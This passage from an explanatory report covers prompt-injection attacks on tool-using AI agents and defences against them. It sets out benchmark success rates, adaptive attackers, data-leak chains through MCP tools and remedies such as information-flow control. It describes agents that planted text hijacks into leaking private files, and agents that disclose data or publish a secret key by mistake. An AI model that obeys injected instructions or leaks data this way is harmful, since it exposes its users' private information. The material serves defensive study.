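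An outside test by Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public contests, was harder. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these contests, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. For OpenAI, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its contest platform on agents that write code, operate a computer or call other tools. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The average was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

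Claude Opus 5 seems to do better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated July 24. In a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Ranking Opus 5 above Astra on these figures would be risky, because the two companies may have used different attacks and safeguards. Anthropic announced newer models on November 9 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the Opus 5 figures no longer describe its latest models.

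Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, called Shade, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one test that used it. Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent runs, each from the point where an outsider could have inserted text. The report advises caution in comparing models, partly because the company had trained the attacker against Claude models. More importantly for tool chains, each attack had a goal that the model could accomplish in a single turn. An agent that leaks a file normally needs at least two turns, because it has to read the file and receive the contents before it can send them. A test of this kind therefore measures whether a model will take one harmful step, and its results can't simply be used as the success rate of a whole chain.

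The setting also changes the results. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

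If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The actual figure of 78.6% suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some situations and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. Retrying helps an attacker, but assuming that attempts are independent can overstate how much.

A model can have a low compromise rate simply because its runs stopped early. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark covering many old and new models, found that on average 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised when a language model judged them, and 15.4% when fixed checks did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 3.2%, but many of its runs had stopped early because they reached a spending limit. The paper warns against interpreting that figure as resistance to the attacks.

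### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests replay prewritten attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), also from October, compares that approach with using an attacker that revises its text in response to the agent. It used 1,024 web-browsing tasks and seven models and allowed up to 64 attempts per task, starting with the original attack. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Original attack | Up to 64 adapted attempts | Adapted, goal is to change the answer | Adapted, goal is to change something in an application |
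|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The models differ little under the original attacks, and the small differences are misleading. Kimi K2 looks more resistant than Sonnet 5 in the first column, but the adaptive attacker succeeded about three times as often against Kimi K2 as against Sonnet 5. An auditor who tested an agent with a fixed set of known attacks could easily choose the wrong model.

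Tool chains mostly end in an action, such as sending a message or changing a file, so the last column is probably the best guide to them. Sonnet 5 was much harder to push into taking actions than into giving false answers, but its 7.9% rate for actions is still nearly four times its overall rate for the original attacks.

This attacker could see whether each attempt worked, which many real attackers can't. Someone who plants text on a web page may never find out what the agents that read it did. But they could first test the attack on the same commercial product.

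There is little evidence about the newest models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon during long office tasks, and PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark to have done so. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in such findings, but its claim implies that Gemini 4 Carbon had withstood the other tests PromptArmor knew of.

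A model that resists attackers can still complete a harmful chain by mistake, as the coding agent that published a secret key did. OpenAI tested for such mistakes in realistic workplace software, using ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.3% of the relevant cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 14.1%. Adding a policy on when to ask for approval lowered Sol's rate to 8.8% but left Astra's about the same, at 4.5%. Astra made these mistakes more often than it failed OpenAI's own injection test, although the two rates come from very different tasks.

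### Rank chains by likelihood, or treat them all as live?

Auditors can use these measurements to list first the chains that a model is most likely to follow. ChainFuzzer partly does this by discarding chains that make no sense as a task, but it still left about 120 candidates per application, too many for a developer to treat as top priority. Most agents that read outside content and do useful work have some path to a dangerous tool. If an auditor marks every such path as urgent, the developer still has to choose which to fix first, with less information.

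The other position is that any chain an attacker could trigger should be fixed, however rarely it runs. Zhao and colleagues counted a chain as successful if it worked once in ten attempts. Wu and colleagues use a filter, but they still warn that developers who see a model refuse may rely on the model as their main defence and leave weak tools unfixed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

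Zhao and colleagues don't count on users to make a chain less likely by refusing suspicious tool calls. They cite usage statistics in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let an agent run everything without approval. They also mention a software flaw that let an attacker bypass the approval step.

Much of the disagreement depends on whose risk is being considered. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe attacks in a test environment, not the probability of a real breach. Suppose, for illustration, that a planted text had a 0.21% chance of working on each agent that read it. A single user whose agent read it once would face little risk. If a thousand agents read it, the attacker could expect to hijack about two of them and would have an 88% chance of hijacking at least one. A company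 with one closely watched agent can reasonably give weight to likelihood, while the maintainer of a popular MCP server has to consider the risk to everyone who installs it.

An estimate of how likely a model is to follow a chain also goes out of date faster than the finding that the chain exists. In Zhao and colleagues' trials, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the number of leaks through the same chain from 0 in 75 attempts to 53, with no change to the tools. Users can often make that switch in a settings menu, perhaps to save money. If an auditor had left the chain out of the report because GPT-5 never followed it, a user who switched would have had no warning.

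The measurements can therefore help decide which chains to repair first, but they are weak grounds for deleting a finding, especially if they come from a fixed set of attacks. The order of repair should also depend on how much harm a chain could do. A chain that erases a company's database once in a hundred attempts should be repaired before one that adds a stray calendar entry half the time.

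## What can be done about a chain once it is found?

A developer can stop a chain by breaking any one of its links. For a Java chain, the developer can change a gadget, restrict which classes the application will rebuild, or stop accepting serialized data from outsiders. Changing a gadget stops only the chains that use it, while refusing outsiders' data also stops chains that nobody has found yet. Remedies for agents similarly vary in how many chains they stop.

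### How developers repaired Java chains

Library developers were slow to change gadgets, and many never did. Sayar and colleagues found a repaired version for eight of the 14 libraries they studied. (The other six are 43% of the 14. The paper reports 37.5% as unpatched, which seems to come from dividing six by 16 repair outcomes.) Developers deleted a class, added a safety check or made a class non-serializable, among other changes. Making the class non-serializable stopped the known attack every time. But other programs may rely on a class, so deleting or restricting it can break them. Some repairs were accidental. For example, Clojure's developers removed a package for unrelated reasons.

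Repairs took between two months and about eleven years. Commons Collections was among the slowest to be repaired, even though many applications depended on it. It had usable gadgets from 2004 to 2015.

Installing the newest version of a library doesn't always help either. Kreyssig and Bartel (2024) tested 46 known chains on 5,455 library versions and 244 versions of Java in *Analyzing Prerequisites of known Deserialization Vulnerabilities on Java Applications*. Nine chains worked with the latest library releases at the time. Two of the Commons Collections chains worked on all 244 versions of Java if the application had an old enough copy of the library. The CVE catalogue didn't cover 27 of the 46 chains, partly because a CVE entry describes a single product, while a chain may need several libraries.

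Kreyssig and Bartel then searched real projects for the libraries that these chains need. They found a complete set in 238 of 2,211 Apache projects and in 147 of 400 well-known GitHub repositories. In the GitHub projects, Commons Collections supplied part of a chain in 1,180 modules, and 1,088 of those used version 3.2.2, which disables InvokerTransformer but leaves other gadgets usable. These counts don't show how many projects were vulnerable, because an application is open to attack only if it also accepts serialized data from an attacker. Moving to Java 16 or later blocks some chains, including the most common ones in these projects.

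Application developers have more options because they control where the data enters. Sayar and colleagues were able to determine how developers responded to 58 flaws in 52 applications.

| Response | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Turned off deserialization | 11 |
| Listed the only classes the application may rebuild | 11 |
| Listed classes the application may not rebuild | 10 |
| Added checks to serializable classes | 8 |
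| Upgraded a library | 7 |
| Restricted network ports or protocols | 7 |
| Changed the configuration | 1 |
| Did nothing, because the product had reached the end of its life | 3 |

A list of forbidden classes stops only the chains its author knows about. A list of permitted classes is stronger, but whoever writes it has to know which classes the application needs. Sayar and colleagues tried to identify those classes from the code of ten applications. All ten accepted very general types, such as a list of any objects, so a permitted list based on the code would have included every serializable class. A developer who knows the application well can write a shorter list, but has to update it as the application changes.

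Upgrading a library is less reliable because an attacker may find another chain. Atlassian upgraded a library to fix a deserialization flaw in Bamboo, its software for building and testing programs. After a second such flaw was discovered, it added lists of permitted and forbidden classes.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, advises developers to refuse serialized objects from untrusted sources, or to use a format that holds only simple values such as numbers and text. Switching to a text format such as XML isn't enough if the program reading it can still build any object the text names. Refusing the data is the most thorough remedy, but it can mean redesigning how an application communicates with its clients.

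### Removing a tool or one of three conditions

Most agents can't avoid untrusted data, because their tasks require reading other people's messages and web pages. But a user can remove another condition that an attack needs. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining the three conditions in Invariant Labs' data-leak pattern: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Companies usually fixed leaks in their own products by blocking external communication. Willison points out that they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources, so those users have to avoid having all three conditions at once.

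Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. In Meta's example of an email assistant, the developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. An agent's properties may also change partway through a session. For example, it could search the web first and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

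Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things, so the rule also covers some destructive actions. But the rule permits an agent that reads untrusted text and makes changes, as long as it has no access to anything sensitive. Such an agent could still do harm, for example by defacing a public web page. Meta also says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

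Removing a condition also removes some of what the agent can do. In later posts, Willison argues that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest condition to remove without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, which it began offering to ordinary ChatGPT users in June 2026. The mode limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but planted instructions can still reach the model and make its answers wrong. OpenAI's head of security described the mode as meant for people at higher risk, because it sacrifices some functions.

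Restrictions on where an agent can send data also have to be thorough. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses Claude could open, but a researcher found a gap and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

An audit can identify which tools supply each condition and which single removal would help most. If five reported chains all end in the same upload tool, removing that tool breaks all five. But this protects only against the chains in the report, and SCAN-MCP found at most about 70% of the real chains on its test servers. Removing a whole condition doesn't require a complete list of chains, but the auditor must recognise every tool that supplies it.

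### Hardening a tool or its description

If users need all the tools in a chain, a developer may be able to make one of them safer, as the vendor of the browser server did with its upload tool. Such repairs take work. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues studied how developers responded to flaws in MCP servers. On average, a repair came 37 days after the flaw became public and changed about 204 lines of code across three files. Four of 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable. Flaws without a repair had been public for an average of 92 days when the study stopped collecting data. Chains that cross several servers may take longer to repair because their tools have different developers.

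A quicker option is to put a warning in the tool's description instead of changing its code. Only 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions that Shi and colleagues collected mentioned security restrictions. Their program, SPELLSMITH, uses a tool's description and arguments to estimate which sensitive operation the tool can perform and which arguments might carry an attacker's data. It adds these estimates to the description, along with the kinds of call the model should refuse. It can also have the model reconsider each call before making it.

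Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4o with 792 attack prompts. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Warning in the description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the likely flaw | 6.69% | 0.04% |

Even a warning about the wrong flaw prevented most of the attacks, so much of the benefit seems to come from making the model more cautious. That caution could also make it refuse legitimate calls, which the experiment didn't measure. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones resist many more attacks without a warning. The main weakness of this remedy is that the model can ignore the description and make the call anyway.

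An audit could make the warnings more specific. In the earlier example, a server has one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. A warning based on the second tool alone would probably mention dangerous commands. An auditor who had found the chain could add that the tool shouldn't run files written earlier in the session. If the developer put the same restriction in the tool's code, it would apply whatever the model did.

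### Asking for approval at the risky step

Another way to keep all the tools is to ask a person before each dangerous call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GitHub Copilot Chat in a popular code editor. Copilot Chat can read data without asking, but the user has to approve its other tool calls.

People tend to approve commands they should refuse. Willison describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent. Partway through, each received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic's automatic alternative, auto mode, would have blocked 89% of the commands. Developers in a paid test may be less careful than they are with their own computers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode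 the default for new sessions in most Claude Code plans. Willison agrees it is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands.

People might pay more attention to approval requests if they were fewer and more informative. An audit can help with both, because it identifies the call at which a chain becomes harmful. For the browser server, a developer could let the agent open pages and click freely but require approval before it uploads a private file. Because the upload would otherwise look routine, the developer could also add an explanation to the request that a page the agent had just visited determined where the file would go.

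### Enforcing rules while the agent runs

These remedies mostly treat a tool the same way whatever data it handles. Information-flow control labels the data by origin or secrecy and uses those labels to decide which operations to block. The same email tool can then send a public report but not a salary list.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present ChainCaps, a program that runs between an agent and its MCP servers, so neither the model nor the servers need to change. It gives each piece of data a budget, which is the set of sinks that the data may still reach. As the data moves along a chain, this budget can shrink but never grow.

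1. Before the agent starts, an operator writes a declaration for each tool. It lists the sinks that data from the tool may reach, the sinks that the tool itself can use, and the most that the tool's results may be permitted to do.
2. The agent reads the spreadsheet and the news. ChainCaps gives the salaries a budget that permits showing them to the user but not sending them over the internet. The budget for the news permits both.
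3. The agent calls a tool that summarises the two. The summary gets only the permissions that both inputs have and that the tool's declaration allows, so the agent may show it to the user but not send it.
4. The agent tries to send the summary. ChainCaps checks the budgets of all the data that may have contributed to the message and blocks the call, because the salaries don't have permission to leave.

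In symbols, if tool *t* turns inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into a result *y*, the result's budget is

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ).

Pass(*t*) is the largest set of permissions that the tool's declaration allows, and ∩ keeps only the permissions that appear in every set. This operation can't add a permission, however many tools the data passes through. Jiang and colleagues use this to prove that if ChainCaps allows a call without an exemption, every source that contributed to the call had permission to reach its sink. An operator can grant an exemption, but only for a single use on a particular request.

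ChainCaps can't trace which parts of the context influenced the model's text, so it keeps one budget for the whole context and tightens it whenever restricted data enters. The budget then applies to everything the model writes. Once the agent has read the salaries, it may not be able to send even an unrelated message until the budget resets.

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, 56 with an attack and 26 without. They ran each task three times with each of five models, both with and without ChainCaps.

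| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | Attacks that succeeded with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Without ChainCaps, all five models completed every harmless task. ChainCaps added about 0.13 milliseconds to a typical tool call. Some attacks still succeeded because ChainCaps couldn't follow the data, for example when the agent wrote a script to run later or passed data between commands in a shell. Jiang and colleagues chose tasks that would provoke harmful combinations, so the rates without ChainCaps don't describe ordinary use.

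The high completion rates may not carry over to harder tasks either. In a set of difficult but harmless scenarios, ChainCaps had a false-alarm rate of 45%. Resetting the context budget between tasks lowered the rate to 20%.

The quality of the declarations matters even more. Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds in a separate test.

| Declarations | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
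|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

These percentages are rough, because they could come from a test with as few as 11 attacks, but the drop for naive declarations is very large. Those declarations were both less secure and less convenient.

An audit could supply much of what a good declaration needs. SCAN-MCP already labels tools' sources and sinks from their code, and Jiang and colleagues name automatic labelling as a next step for their work. But if the audit missed one of the ways a tool can send data out, the declaration would omit that sink too, and ChainCaps might allow the leak. For tools with incomplete declarations, ChainCaps can search names and descriptions for keywords. In the researchers' tests, this found every sink but also raised many false alarms.

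### How FIDES and CaMeL differ

In FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues, a secrecy label can list who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES allows an action with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted has entered the agent's context. It allows the agent to send data if the context is trusted or if every recipient may read that data.

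FIDES keeps the context trusted by storing untrusted results in variables, which the main model can pass to other tools without reading them. A second model, which has no tools, can extract limited information from a variable, such as one choice from a fixed list. The main model can also read the full text, but FIDES then restricts what the agent may do.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is stricter. Its main model writes the whole plan as a program before seeing any tool results, so an attacker's text can't change the plan. But the agent also can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what a message says, such as working through a to-do list. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds that CaMeL needs every tool's output format to be documented, because the program has to process results that the model hasn't seen. The paper describes writing this documentation as a modest, one-time job for each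 set of tools.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in the AgentDojo tests in 2025. *CapLite* (November 2026) tested CaMeL with small models and found that it let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. CaMeL used about 93,700 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per task, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent. CapLite, the paper's own defence, let through no attacks and used 17,100 tokens per task. The published ratios imply that agents with either defence completed a little under 30% of their tasks while under attack.

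In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced the success rate of newly generated attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest of the defences tested. But the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 90% with another defence that let through 7.5% of attacks. That trade-off may be acceptable for an agent that handles payroll, but probably not for one that organises reading lists.

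Jiang and colleagues also compared ChainCaps with FIDES. On recorded GPT-5.1 runs, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the attacks, and their partial reproduction of FIDES, which covered only its labelling, blocked 16.1%. They caution against using these figures to rank the two systems.

### Do fixed rules miss context or block useful work?

Strict enforcement of fixed rules lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, which critics can cite as evidence that it blocks useful work. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge the drop but argue that the usual comparison is unfair, because the protected agents had to finish without help while the unprotected ones could act as if a person had approved everything.

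They suggest asking a person only when a call breaks a rule. Even a basic form of information-flow control then needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals, with no loss in completed tasks. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and takes the rules into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data, such as an email containing ten tasks, so that the user answers one request instead of approving each later call. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks with no approvals. But one careless answer can now cover all ten tasks, and Anthropic's study suggests that careless answers are common.

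Letting a person approve exceptions, instead of blocking every violation, can help agents complete many more tasks. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to shell commands, where some of the attacks on ChainCaps had succeeded. Agents completed 88.2% of a set of knowledge tasks when a person could approve exceptions, and 58.8% when Flowsh blocked every violation. The difference was smaller on a set of command-line tasks, where they completed 67.8% with approvals and 61.8% without. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that works out which permitted steps would let a blocked agent continue, so a violation doesn't have to end the task.

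The complaint that rules miss context is harder to answer. Labels capture some context, since a label listing permitted readers lets an enforcement program distinguish a message to the user's team from the same message to a stranger. A rule about the email tool alone can't do that. But somebody has to supply the right labels. FIDES's rules would probably have let the coding agent publish its user's secret key, because the user had asked it to publish the project and no outsider was involved. ChainCaps could have stopped the leak only if the operator had declared that the file must stay private and ChainCaps could detect the file leaving.

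More detailed rules can capture more context, but *SPA* (2026) points out that security then depends on every tool's rules being correct and complete. Kolluri and colleagues leave one of these decisions to people. Prudentia asks them about the particular call and can't ask for general permission to treat private data as public, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation.

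An audit can reduce the work of writing rules by showing which tools appear in many chains and so need the most careful rules. For the other tools, the operator can keep a cautious default that requires approval whenever private data would leave the system. This default also partly protects against chains that the audit missed, though it causes some unnecessary approval requests.
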